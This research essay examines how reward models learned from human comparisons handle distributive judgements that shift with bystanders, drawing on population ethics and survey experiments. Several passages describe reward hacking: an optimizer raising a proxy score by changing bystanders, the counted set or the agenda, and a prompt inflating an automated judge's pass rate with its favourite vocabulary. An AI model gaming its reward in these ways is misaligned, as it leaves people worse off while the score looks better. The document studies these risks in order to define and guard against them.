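# Exploiting reward models whose distributive judgements depend on who else is affected

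## Reversals, separability and reward models

A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's outputs or outcomes and stands in for human judgement during training. Developers rely on reward models because asking people about every output would cost too much. Some of these judgements concern distribution, meaning how much welfare each person ends up with. When people choose between two distributions, they sometimes reverse their choice if the number or welfare of people the choice does not affect changes.

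Bystanders are people whose welfare is the same under every option. A beneficiary-dependent reversal is a switch in the ranking of two options that comes only from changing which bystanders exist or how well off they are. A beneficiary is any person whose welfare enters the judgement or the score. A reward model that keeps such reversals may follow human judgement more closely than one that ignores bystanders, but it may also be easier to exploit. The optimizer, meaning the system that trains or searches to raise the score, may be able to raise it by altering the bystanders or who is counted, while leaving people worse off.

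### Fitting a reward to comparisons, then optimizing it

Learning a reward from human choices took its current form in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), where a human overseer compared short stretches of an agent's behaviour, and those comparisons replaced a reward supplied by the environment. For language models, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe a three-stage routine in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. They then collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask annotators which is better, and fit a reward model to the choices. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

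The fitting stage usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the reward of answer y to prompt x. The probability that an annotator picks y over y′ is then

P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)])

Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an option whose reward is higher by 2 has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts r to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. In most current systems, r is a language model with a final layer that returns a single number.

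The formula contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Adding 100 to the reward of every answer to one prompt changes no predicted probability, so the comparisons cannot be used to distinguish the new reward model from the old one. If one outcome scores 17 in one situation and another scores 10 in a different situation, the comparisons alone therefore do not show that the first outcome is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that developers judge a reward model by its accuracy on fresh comparisons, its calibration and its downstream effects, and not read the raw score as an absolute utility. This is especially important when an optimizer can change the situation as well as the answer.

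Other kinds of reward model include language-model judges, which score answers directly, and rubrics, which list the criteria for a good answer; *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes both. Where the task allows it, developers use programs such as unit tests to score answers. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) treat all of these as compressions of a richer human objective that can give quite different behaviours the same score.

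In the last stage the developers maximize the average reward minus a penalty of τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's answers have drifted from those of a reference model, usually the fine-tuned one. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/τ), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give this formula in slightly different notation in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. If two answers start out equally likely and differ by 2 in reward, the better-scoring one becomes about 7 times as likely as the other when τ = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when τ = 0.2. Halpern and colleagues note that errors that look minor in the reward can grow in this way. Best-of-n sampling is a simpler method that leaves the language model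 unchanged, draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score.

### Separability and the running example

The property that rules out reversals has a standard definition in population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares populations by the number and welfare of the people in them. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, write X + Z for the population that combines X with Z. A ranking is separable if, for any populations X, Y and Z,

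X + Z is better than Y + Z exactly when X is better than Y.

Z consists of the bystanders described above, who exist in both outcomes. Tarsney and Thomas call this group the background population. Under a separable ranking, one can remove Z from both outcomes and compare what remains.

A simple example shows how separability fails. Let the score of a distribution be total welfare minus the gap between the best-off and the worst-off person. The formula and numbers are illustrative and don't come from any published reward model. Two people can have welfare levels of either (5, 5) or (4, 9), and a bystander at 15 may or may not be present.

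| Distribution | Total | Gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| (4, 9) | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| (5, 5, 15) | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| (4, 9, 15) | 28 | 11 | 17 |

(5, 5) scores 2 points higher than (4, 9) without the bystander, but 2 points lower when the bystander is at 15. Moving from (5, 5) to (4, 9) always adds 3 to the total. When the two people are alone, the move also opens a gap of 5. When the bystander is at 15, that person sets the top of the range, so only the fall from 5 to 4 widens it, by 1. The ranking flips when the bystander's welfare passes 7. Above 9, the bystander's exact level doesn't affect the scores, so (5, 5) gets 15 and (4, 9) gets 17 whether the bystander is at 15 or 1,500.

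For two or more people, the score is a sum that counts the worst-off person twice, the best-off person not at all, and everyone else once. Adding the bystander at 15 makes the bystander the best-off person, so the weight on the person at 9 rises from zero to one. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020), an earlier version of the same paper, discusses both the family of views that subtract a penalty for inequality from the total and the family that weight people by rank. The two families coincide when the number of people is fixed and differ when it varies.

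The reversal also occurs with a less crude measure of inequality than the best-to-worst gap. One formula in the 2020 version takes the total and subtracts α times the number of people times the average difference in welfare between two people drawn at random (the same person may be drawn twice), with α between 0 and ½. With α at 0.4, (5, 5) scores 10 and (4, 7) scores 9.8. Adding a bystander at 15 reverses the order, with scores of about 19.7 and 20.1.

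A sum of individual terms cannot produce such a reversal. Suppose the score of a distribution is f(w₁) + f(w₂) + …, where f depends on one person's welfare alone. Ranking (5, 5) above (4, 9) without the bystander requires f(5) + f(5) > f(4) + f(9). Ranking (4, 9, 15) above (5, 5, 15) requires f(4) + f(9) + f(15) > f(5) + f(5) + f(15). The f(15) terms cancel, leaving the opposite of the first inequality. Tarsney and Thomas call rankings of this summed kind additive. Every additive ranking is separable, but a few separable rankings are not additive, such as a version of leximin, the rule that compares the worst-off first and moves on to the next worst-off only to break ties. A separable target, meaning a reward constrained to be such a sum, therefore cannot produce beneficiary-dependent reversals.

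It need not be indifferent to inequality, however. Let f count each unit of welfare up to 5 in full and each unit above 5 at a tenth. Then (5, 5) scores 10 and (4, 9) scores 9.4. Add the bystander at 15 and the scores are 16 and 15.4. The lead of 0.6 stays where it was. Prioritarianism, the view that a given benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, has this additive form. What an additive score cannot express is a concern about how people stand relative to one another, and that concern gives egalitarians a reason to break separability. (Average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by mean welfare, breaks it for a different reason.)

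### A consistent ranking, a shifting description, a sequence of decisions

The running score is consistent, even though its ranking of (5, 5) and (4, 9) flips when the bystander is added. It places four different distributions in a single order: (4, 9, 15) at 17, (5, 5, 15) at 15, (5, 5) at 10 and (4, 9) at 8. The flip looks inconsistent when the bystander is left out of the description. A ranking that assigns one number to each whole distribution can contain no cycle, because a distribution on a cycle would need a number higher than its own. Tarsney and Thomas define every ranking of populations as transitive, whether or not it is separable.

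Non-separability therefore does not by itself make a money pump possible. A money pump is a series of steps, each approved when taken, that ends at the starting point or somewhere worse, at a net loss. If the same score is applied to the whole distribution at every step, each approved step raises the score, so the series cannot return to its starting point. But this does not make the ranking safe to optimize. Tarsney and Thomas (in the 2020 version) suggest that agents who accept non-additive views may be open to a novel form of manipulation. An optimizer that can influence the bystanders can change a verdict without changing anything for the people the choice affects.

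Description dependence, by contrast, means ranking the same outcomes differently when someone words or groups them differently. A reward model for text takes words as input, so it can give different scores to two accurate descriptions of the same outcome. In another invented example, outcome P scores 7 under one description and 9 under another, while Q scores 8. These scores don't fit any consistent ranking of outcomes, so someone who controls the wording can get approval to move from P to Q and then back to P, charging a small fee each time.

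Menu dependence, ranking two options differently when other options come or go, can do similar damage. A related effect is documented in reward modelling. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a separate free reward for each answer, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the probability that a random annotator prefers the answer to a random rival from the candidate set. Borda scores are sensitive to near-duplicates. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B and 40% prefer B to A, so A ranks first. Now add C, a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B that every annotator ranks just below B. A still wins 60% of the time against a random rival, but B now wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, an average of 70%. B therefore overtakes A, although no annotator has changed their opinion of A or B.

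In that example, the dependence comes from the set of candidate answers used to fit the model. Once fitted, a model that scores each answer separately gives A the same score regardless of the other candidates, so adding or removing candidates does not change how it ranks any two answers to a given prompt. A judge that compares several answers side by side might rank the same two differently when the other candidates change.

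The order of decisions can change the result even when the score is consistent. Suppose the starting point is (5, 5, 3), which scores 11 on the running score, and there are two proposals: one raises the third person from 3 to 15, and the other moves the first two from (5, 5) to (4, 9). If the raise comes first, both proposals pass, and the score climbs to 15 and then to 17. If the move to (4, 9) comes first, it fails because it would lower the score from 11 to 10. The raise then passes, and the sequence ends at (5, 5, 15). Whoever sets the agenda, the order in which proposals come up, therefore chooses the result. This is not a money pump, since every approved step raises the same score. A pump becomes possible when the counted set, the people over whom the score is computed, changes between decisions. When the third person has 15, the move from (5, 5) to (4, 9) passes if all three people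 are counted, and the move back passes if only the two affected people are counted.

### What counts as an exploit

An exploit is a course of action that raises the score while making the outcome worse by a standard fixed beforehand. If the score itself were the standard, exploits would be impossible, since anything that raised the score would count as an improvement. If critics could choose the standard afterwards, they could call almost any result an exploit. The reversal shows that the choice of standard can determine whether a move is an exploit. With the bystander at 15, moving two people from (5, 5) to (4, 9) raises the score from 15 to 17. This is worse by the score of the two affected people alone, which falls from 10 to 8, but better by total welfare, and the arithmetic doesn't settle which standard to use.

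*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes the same structure formally. It calls a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if there are two policies (rules of behaviour) that they rank in opposite orders. Its example is a robot cleaning a house in which the attic, bedroom and kitchen matter equally. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, while the true reward ranks them the other way. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, no such pair exists.

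Two of their results bear on reversals. Hackability is symmetric, so a hackable pair remains hackable when the proxy and the true reward are swapped. And if the optimizer may use any randomized policy, every pair of rewards is hackable unless the two rank all policies the same way or one of them is constant. A separable reward is therefore hackable relative to a non-separable true reward, and vice versa. Hackability shows that two standards disagree, but we need other grounds to decide which one is authoritative. Even then, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, hackability does not establish whether the policy that training produces does harm.

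Experimenters get around the difficulty by using a stand-in for the truth. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. They had it label 100,000 comparisons, fitted smaller proxy models to those labels, and then optimized against the proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell as optimization went on. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the permitted KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. On that law, doubling the divergence that the data can support requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons, so collecting more labels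 raises the achievable gain only slowly. Both experiments scored answers to general prompts rather than distributions of welfare, and their gold models were themselves only reward models.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, therefore asks researchers to state what their independent check measures and not to treat it as an oracle. In one of Wahi's cases, a revised prompt adopted an automated judge's favourite vocabulary, which raised one of the judge's pass rates from 23.1% to 80.0% but left precision at finding defects unchanged. Many would call that reward hacking, but it falls just outside the definition of an exploit used here because nothing measured got worse. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. That is a sensible threshold for "worse", but applying it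 still requires a true reward to measure with.

The standard for distributions of welfare has two natural candidates. One is that someone loses and nobody gains. Hardly anyone would defend such a change, so a case where a reward model favours one is strong evidence against the model. A pure loss can never raise the running score while the counted set stays the same, because the score's weights of two, one and zero are never negative. An exploit by this standard therefore has to change what goes into the score. For example, three people at 2, 9 and 9 score 13 together. If the person at 2 is dropped from the counted set and one of the others falls to 8, the score of (8, 9) is 16, even though one person has lost a unit and nobody has gained.

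The other candidate is the same score taken over everyone, with the list of people drawn up before the optimizer acts. In the case just given, that score falls from 13 to 12, so the change is an exploit by both standards. The whole-population score can also rule out changes in which some people gain and others lose more, which the pure-loss test always allows. Its weakness is that it depends on the reward model's values. It can't rule out the reversal in the running example, because the whole-population score itself produces that reversal. It also misses some pure losses. For example, cutting the best-off person in (4, 9, 15) from 15 to 10 leaves the score at 17.

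Both fail to detect some changes. If that person is cut from 15 to 10 and the one at 9 is raised to 9.5, the score over everyone rises to 17.5 and somebody has gained, but total welfare drops from 28 to 23.5. To count that as an exploit, a tester has to adopt a further standard, such as total welfare, before the optimizer runs.

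## Evidence that people's judgements depend on bystanders

Researchers have tested separability by keeping the choice for some people fixed and changing only what happens to everyone else. Michaelson (2015), in *Biases in choices about fairness*, surveyed 288 people in several New York City parks. Respondents acted as prize administrators for a class of 100 high-school students and chose between two packages of scholarships, which a computer would then hand out at random.

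In the first version, package A gave $2,500 to 33 students and nothing to 67, while package B gave $2,400 to 34 students and nothing to 66. Since 66 students got nothing under either package, the choice was whether 33 of the other 34 got $2,500 and one got nothing, or all 34 got $2,400. The second version kept that choice but gave the other 66 students $2,400 each under both packages. The third had the same final prizes as the first but split the game into two rounds. The first round eliminated 66 students, and the respondent then chose a package for the 34 who remained.

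| What the other 66 students get | Respondents choosing the more equal package | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75 of 96 | 78% |
| $2,400 each | 83 of 96 | 86% |
| Nothing, after elimination in round one | 87 of 96 | 91% |

Most people chose the more equal package, B, in every version, and a separable score can match them. For example, the sum of the square roots of the prizes is about 16 higher for B whether the other 66 students get nothing or $2,400. The running score, total minus gap, is 800 higher for A in the first version but 1,600 higher for B in the second, so in the first it would rank the packages differently from most respondents.

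Nobody answered both the first version and one of the others, so the counts don't show how many individuals would reverse their choice. If the groups were alike, between 8% and 35% would answer the first two versions differently. It would be 35% if everyone who chose A in one version would choose B in the other.

The evidence for even the smaller figure is weak. Michaelson reports a p-value of 0.0273 for the rise from 75 to 83, meaning that a rise this large would occur less than 3% of the time if the bystanders made no difference. A one-sided binomial test reproduces this value exactly, but only if it treats 75 in 96 as the known population rate, when that rate also came from a sample. A two-sample test, which allows for chance in both groups, gives a p-value of about 0.13 (two-sided), and the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −2 to 19 percentage points. The same correction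 raises the p-value for the two-round result from 0.0011 to about 0.017, so the evidence for that result is stronger.

The two-round result, however, is not a beneficiary-dependent reversal. The final prizes are the same as in the first version, so it looks more like description dependence. (The rounds take place in public, and a respondent might think it worse to be the only loser in the second round than one of 67 losers in a single draw.)

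Michaelson took the figures from the Allais paradox, in which people switch their preference between two gambles when an outcome common to both changes. Because the computer awards the prizes at random, each student faces such a gamble. A respondent who considered only which gamble a student would want could therefore show the same shift without caring how the students compare with one another.

### Adding the same group to both sides

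Economists who measure inequality use a property close to separability, called decomposability. If two groups have the same size and total income but one is more unequal, decomposability requires that it remain the more unequal after an identical third group joins each of them. Amiel and Cowell (1992), in *Measurement of Income Inequality*, asked students about this property and concluded that not everyone accepts it. Their sample eventually covered 1,108 students in the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and Germany.

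The students first judged whether (4, 8, 9) or (5, 6, 10) was more unequal, or whether the two were the same. They then compared (4, 7, 7, 8, 9) with (5, 6, 7, 7, 10), which adds two people at 7 to each distribution. Students who gave the same answer both times conformed to decomposability. A later question stated the principle in words, and students could reply that nobody could tell without the exact distributions.

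Ueda and Hasegawa (2002), in *Perception of Income Distribution*, gave the questionnaire to 398 students at two Japanese universities. They compared their results with the rates in Amiel and Cowell's (1999) book on the original questionnaires. Jancewicz (2016), in *Measurement of Income Inequality Re-examined*, gave a Polish translation to 132 students in Warsaw and interviewed some of them afterwards.

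| Study | Same answer to both numerical pairs | Agreed in words | Could not tell | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amiel and Cowell | 57% | 40% | 45% | 11% |
| Ueda and Hasegawa | 57% | 30% | 51% | 17% |
| Jancewicz | about 50% | 27% | 69% | 5% |

Of the students who changed their numerical answers, some reversed their ranking and others moved between "the same" and a definite ranking. Random guessing among the three answers would produce matching answers a third of the time and a full reversal 22% of the time. Some of the changes were slips. The triples (4, 8, 9) and (5, 6, 10) are mirror images around 7, and Jancewicz found that some students noticed this symmetry with three people but missed it with five.

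The symmetry can also hide dependence on bystanders. The gap between best-off and worst-off is 5 in all four distributions, so a student who judged inequality by that gap would answer "the same" twice and be counted as supporting decomposability. Yet a penalty on that gap produces the reversal in the running example.

In the Polish sample, the students' numerical and verbal answers were almost unrelated. Only 16% supported decomposability in both, compared with about 14% if the answers had been unrelated. This makes it hard to treat either set of answers as a measure of a settled view.

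Judging which distribution is more unequal also differs from judging which is better. *Risk and Inequality Perceptions* (Amiel and Cowell, 2001) lists decomposability as a standard axiom for social welfare too, but the students answered only about inequality. Someone could accept decomposability for inequality and still reverse their preference between two distributions with different totals when bystanders are added. For example, variance satisfies decomposability, but a person who scores distributions by total welfare minus variance would prefer (5, 5) to (4, 9), by 10 to 6.75. With three bystanders at 6, they would prefer (4, 9, 6, 6, 6) to (5, 5, 6, 6, 6), by 28.44 to 27.76.

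### Choices between treatments

Health economists usually compare policies by adding up quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines length of life with its quality. This assumes separability, meaning that the choice between two policies doesn't depend on the health of people unaffected by that choice. Turpcu, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2012), in *How to Aggregate Health?*, tested that assumption in two experiments with 345 students. The students chose between two treatments that led to different distributions of health, and only the health of the unaffected patients varied across the questions. This is closer to a test of beneficiary-dependent reversals than the inequality questionnaires are, because the students chose between treatments.

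In the implicit frame, the students had to work out which outcomes the treatments had in common, whereas in the explicit frame the question stated them. The proportion of violations of separability was 44% under the implicit frame and 28% under the explicit frame in the first experiment, and 31% and 8% respectively in the second.

Some violations would appear even if the unaffected patients made no difference, because people don't always answer the same question in the same way. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of going against the person's usual preference, 18% of pairs of answers would disagree, and with a 20% chance, 32% would. Careless answering could therefore account for a rate like 31%. With a rate of 8%, at most about 4% of answers could have been slips, so the students in that condition must have been fairly consistent.

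Dolan and Robinson (2001), in *The measurement of preferences over the distribution of benefits*, studied the related question of how people trade total health against equality. From two studies with 71 respondents in total, they concluded that reference points, the levels against which people judge gains and losses, have an important influence on the answers. They warned against using such results in a formula as fixed measures of concern for equality. A bystander's health could be a reference point, and changing the bystander might then change the answer without revealing any stable concern about inequality.

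*E‐learning and health inequality aversion* reports that health surveys using one standard questionnaire typically find a high proportion of respondents who would not give up any equality for greater total health. Some would even lower the health of the better-off group with no gain for the worse-off, which is a pure loss, so the pure-loss standard for an exploit is more controversial than it first appears. But the paper cautions that such surveys are vulnerable to framing effects, and a preference for equality does not by itself show a reversal.

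### Mistakes or a concern for the whole pattern

One reading of these results is that people make mistakes, either by overlooking what the options have in common or by responding to the wording. The health experiments support this, since stating the common outcomes cut violations by 16 percentage points in one and 23 in the other. Michaelson's two-round version also supports it, since describing the same prizes differently changed more people's choices than changing the bystanders' prizes did.

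Another possible explanation for the fall under the explicit frame is that respondents see the shared outcomes set apart and take this as a hint to ignore them. The experiments show that presentation matters, but not which answer people would stand by after reflection. Turpcu and colleagues question whether there is a single correct ("canonical") way to present social choices.

The other reading is that people care about the overall pattern, which includes bystanders. The best support comes from a different question in the inequality questionnaires, which asked students to compare (1, 4, 7, 10, 13) with (1, 5, 6, 10, 13). One unit moves from the person at 7 to the person at 4, and the other three people are bystanders. The transfer narrows the gap between the two people involved, yet 42% of Amiel and Cowell's students, 42% of the Polish students and 43% of the Japanese students judged the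 second distribution more unequal.

Students explained to Jancewicz that the transfer made evenly spaced incomes uneven and left the poorest person further from the rest. When the interviewer pointed out that their numerical answers conflicted with the general principle that such transfers reduce inequality, they reluctantly changed either those answers or their support for the principle. Concern for the poorest person's isolation depends on that person, who is a bystander to the transfer, and is not obviously a mistake. The evidence is indirect, because the questionnaire did not ask the students to compare (4, 7) and (5, 6) alone.

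Like the running score, a concern of this kind can be consistent. *Old and new joint characterizations of leximin and variants of rank-weighted utilitarianism* gives an example in which the worst-off person's welfare has a weight of 0.7 and everyone else's has a weight of 0.1. Then (10, 20, 90, 100) beats (8, 30, 90, 100), by 28 to 27.6. If the two bystanders are at 1 and 0 instead of 90 and 100, the second option wins, by 3.9 to 3.1, because the person who drops from 10 to 8 is no longer the worst-off.

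Philosophers disagree about whether such a concern is justified, and evidence that people have it would not settle the dispute. *Counterfactual Desirability* argues that the preferences in the Allais paradox seem intuitively rational, or at least not irrational, which casts doubt on separability. *The Ethical Basis of Severity as a Priority Setting Criterion in Healthcare* treats dependence on other people's health as a serious problem. It gives the example of a man in poor health whose illness counts as less severe on an egalitarian account only because everyone else's health has fallen to his level.

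Sincere concerns can also produce data that look like errors. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person who cares how a decision rule treats people across many cases, for example whether it harms one group disproportionately. A comparison about a single case doesn't show what the rule does in other cases, so the person has to guess, and different guesses can lead to different answers. This only partly matches the effect of bystanders, because the missing information is about the rule's other decisions, not other people in the same case. They argue formally and don't estimate how often people reverse their judgements.

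An experimenter could separate the two readings by asking each person to make the same choice several times, sometimes with the same bystanders and sometimes with different ones. If people switched no more often when the bystanders changed than when the question was repeated, noise would be enough to explain the switches. A real concern should produce switches mostly in one direction and at predictable levels of the bystander's welfare. Someone who judged by the running score, for instance, would switch only once as that welfare rose. Framing can also push answers in one direction, so the experimenter would need to vary the wording as well. The experimenter would then need to show people their conflicting answers and ask which they wanted to keep.

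Without such an experiment, the size of the effect remains very uncertain. Estimates from the health experiments alone range from 8% to 44%, depending on the frame and the experiment, and Michaelson's interval includes zero. The samples were students and visitors to New York parks, who made hypothetical choices for other people. Michaelson surveyed respondents only once, as did Ueda and Hasegawa, so their results cannot show whether the same person would reverse again a month later. Developers therefore have no reliable reversal rate that a reward model should reproduce. If annotators' comparisons contain reversals, developers would need to repeat questions and vary the wording to find out how many of those reversals the annotators would endorse.

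## Which reward models keep a reversal and which erase it

Suppose most annotators prefer (5, 5) to (4, 9) when the two people are alone, but reverse that preference when a bystander is at 15. A reward model trained on their choices may learn both preferences, or it may apply one of them in both cases. The result depends on whether the training record includes the bystander and on the form of the score.

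### Opposite rankings in two prompts, a cycle in one

In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a choice equal a difference in rewards:

log [P(y over y′) / P(y′ over y)] = r(x, y) − r(x, y′)

In an invented example, one prompt describes the two people alone and another adds the bystander at 15. If 88% of annotators choose (5, 5) in the first and 88% choose (4, 9) in the second, a reward of 2 for (5, 5) and 0 for (4, 9) fits the first prompt, and the reverse fits the second. The formula never compares rewards from different prompts, so the two sets of choices don't conflict. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) requires preferences to be complete and transitive within each state, which for a language model is the prompt, but places no condition on how preferences in different states relate. A scalar reward (one number per answer) can therefore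 represent a beneficiary-dependent reversal as long as its input mentions the bystander.

A scalar reward model cannot represent cyclic preferences among answers to the same prompt. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three answers in which two-thirds of annotators prefer the first to the second, two-thirds prefer the second to the third, and two-thirds prefer the third to the first. To match these proportions, a Bradley–Terry model would need a reward difference of log 2, about 0.69, for each pair, so the three differences would have to sum to about 2.08. But reward differences around a cycle always sum to zero. The best-fitting model therefore gives all three answers the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair, as if the annotators were indifferent.

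Trying to ignore bystanders can produce cycles. For example, an annotator might apply the running score (total minus gap) in each comparison only to the people whose welfare differs between the two options.

- (5, 5, 15) beats (4, 9, 15) by 10 to 8, because the third person is a bystander and drops out.
- (5, 5, 16) beats (5, 5, 15) by 16 to 15, because only the third person counts.
- (4, 9, 15) beats (5, 5, 16) by 17 to 15, because all three people count.

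This annotator's verdicts form a cycle even though bystanders never affect them, so an annotator can leave bystanders out of every comparison and still not have a separable ranking. A scalar reward can't learn this annotator's choices, though it can learn the choices, including the reversal, of an annotator who always counts everyone.

### Sums and scores of the whole distribution

A sum over people, f(w₁) + f(w₂) + …, erases the reversal because it must give (5, 5) and (4, 9) the same difference in score in both prompts. If the two prompts supply equally many comparisons with the percentages above, the best-fitting difference is zero. If one prompt supplies more, the model learns that prompt's ranking for both, with some loss of accuracy. The sum also removes menu dependence, but description dependence can remain. When a language model estimates each person's welfare from text, rewording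 the text can change the estimates and therefore the ranking.

A score that takes in the whole distribution may or may not keep the reversal. Rank-weighted scores, such as the running score, generally do.

The Nash product, which multiplies everyone's welfare together, mostly erases the reversal. It gives (5, 5) a score of 25 and (4, 9) a score of 36, and a bystander at 15 multiplies both by 15. As long as all welfare levels are positive, the logarithm of the product is a sum of individual logarithms, so the ranking is separable. But a bystander at zero makes every product zero, and a bystander at −1 reverses the order. Some versions take the nth root of the product for n people, so that larger populations don't score higher just for being larger. This brings reversals back when the options contain different numbers of people. One person at 4 scores less than two people at 2 and 9 (4 against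 about 4.2), but if a bystander at 100 is added to both options, the first scores higher (20 against about 12.2).

Like the sum, these scores do not depend on the menu of options once their formula is fixed, and they depend on wording only if the welfare levels are taken from text. A language model that outputs one number for a text is less constrained, because it can learn a rank-weighted score or a sum and still respond to the wording.

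### Models that compare two answers

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward with a pairwise preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first answer. The model's estimates for three pairs of answers need not come from three rewards, so it can represent the two-thirds cycle exactly. It can also give opposite rankings for prompts with different bystanders and, like any model that takes text as input, can respond to wording.

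When preferences form a cycle, there is no best answer to train towards. Munos and colleagues instead look for a policy π*, a rule for choosing answers at random, that does as well as possible against its strongest rival:

π* = arg max over π of [min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)]

This is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each pick a policy and each player's payoff is the probability that people prefer that player's answer. No other policy can beat it more than half the time. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that adding a KL penalty makes the equilibrium unique.

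Munos and colleagues illustrate the difference with three groups of people. One group prefers answer 2 to answer 1, another prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs, so no group's preferences form a cycle, but the pooled preferences do. If the first group makes up 30.3% of the population and the others 34.8% each, a Bradley–Terry reward ranks answer 1 slightly ahead, and maximizing it produces answer 1 every time. If the first group becomes slightly larger than the others, maximizing the reward always produces answer 2 instead. The equilibrium policy gives answers 1 and 2 with a probability of 34.8% each and answer 3 with a probability of 30.3%, and these probabilities change only slightly when the group sizes do.

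Pairwise models can also move menu dependence from the rewards to the policy. In the earlier example of near-duplicates, 60% of annotators preferred A to B, but adding a clumsy paraphrase of B pushed B's reward above A's. In a pairwise model, A still beats each of the others 60% of the time, so the equilibrium policy always gives A. The menu matters again when preferences form a cycle. If the three groups are equal, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time, but removing answer 3 makes it always give answer 2, even though the model's preference between answers 1 and 2 hasn't changed.

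A model can also represent cycles explicitly. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, add a cyclic term to the difference in rewards:

s(y, y′) = r(y) − r(y′) + v(y)ᵀ W v(y′)

Here v(y) is a list of numbers describing answer y, and the matrix W is skew-symmetric, so swapping the two answers flips the sign of the term. In the simplest case, v(y) is an arrow on a circle, and the term is a constant times the sine of the angle between the two answers' arrows. With three arrows spaced 120 degrees apart and a constant of 0.8, the term is 0.69 for each step around the circle, which reproduces the two-thirds cycle.

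An earlier design, the General Preference Model, used only the cyclic term. Huang and colleagues prove that, for some cycles, that design cannot represent an answer that beats every member, however long the list v is. Their model can do so by giving the answer a high r. It also lets the prompt set the strength of the cyclic term, so mentioning a bystander could strengthen or weaken a cycle as well as reverse a ranking. They report a 1.23% improvement on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, with the small model Gemma-2B-it. The gain is modest and on general prompts, and it doesn't show that people would endorse the cycles the model learned.

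r can represent the reversal without the cyclic term. Developers who want to keep reversals but exclude cycles can therefore use a scalar reward whose input includes everyone affected and every bystander. This also prevents an optimizer from gaining reward by going around a cycle.

Some cycles come from how people combine objectives. Suppose an annotator picks the option with the higher total unless its gap is wider than the other option's by more than 4. They would prefer (4.5, 7.5) to (5, 5) and (4, 10) to (4.5, 7.5), but (5, 5) to (4, 10). The same annotator would produce no cycle if asked about only the total or only the gap. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) distinguish this source of cycles from inconsistency within a single objective. When they had language-model judges assess each objective separately, cycles became less common but did not disappear. Their method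 therefore keeps the objectives separate and trains a policy to do well on whichever objective it is currently worst at, compared with policies close to a reference model.

### Rewards adapted to one person

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, propose a model that reads some of a person's past comparisons and predicts that person's choice on a new pair, without retraining. They assume each person has a scalar Bradley–Terry reward, computed from a fixed set of features of the prompt and answer. One person's reward therefore can't rank answers in a cycle, and a third option can't change how it ranks two others.

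A reward model can keep a reversal only if its features include the bystanders. If they don't, examples that all involved a bystander at 15 would suggest that the person simply prefers (4, 9), and the model would predict the same choice for two people alone. Wording can also matter if it changes the features.

Sun and colleagues prove that such a model can remain wrong about some people however many choices it is given, because a choice shows which option a person prefers but not how strongly. Adding response times solves this problem, since quick answers tend to indicate strong preferences. They describe adaptation from choices alone as impossible even for expressive models, but their proof covers only a single-layer transformer with a simplified form of attention.

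### When the record or the representation leaves the bystanders out

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the model's input. In one example, the hidden context is users' income. An assistant for college applicants learns from users who are mostly well off and don't want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so it mentions the grant less, which hurts the students who need it.

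Bystanders become hidden context when annotators see the whole distribution but the record includes only the people the choice affects. Suppose annotators follow the running score without error, and 70% of the comparisons include a bystander at 15 while the rest include nobody else. In the record, 70% of choices then favour (4, 9). A reward model fitted to this record gives (4, 9) a lead of 0.85 in every case, including those without a bystander, where every annotator would have chosen (5, 5). If only half the comparisons include the bystander, the two options get equal rewards. A developer looking at the record would think the annotators were unsure or disagreed, although they all followed the same rule.

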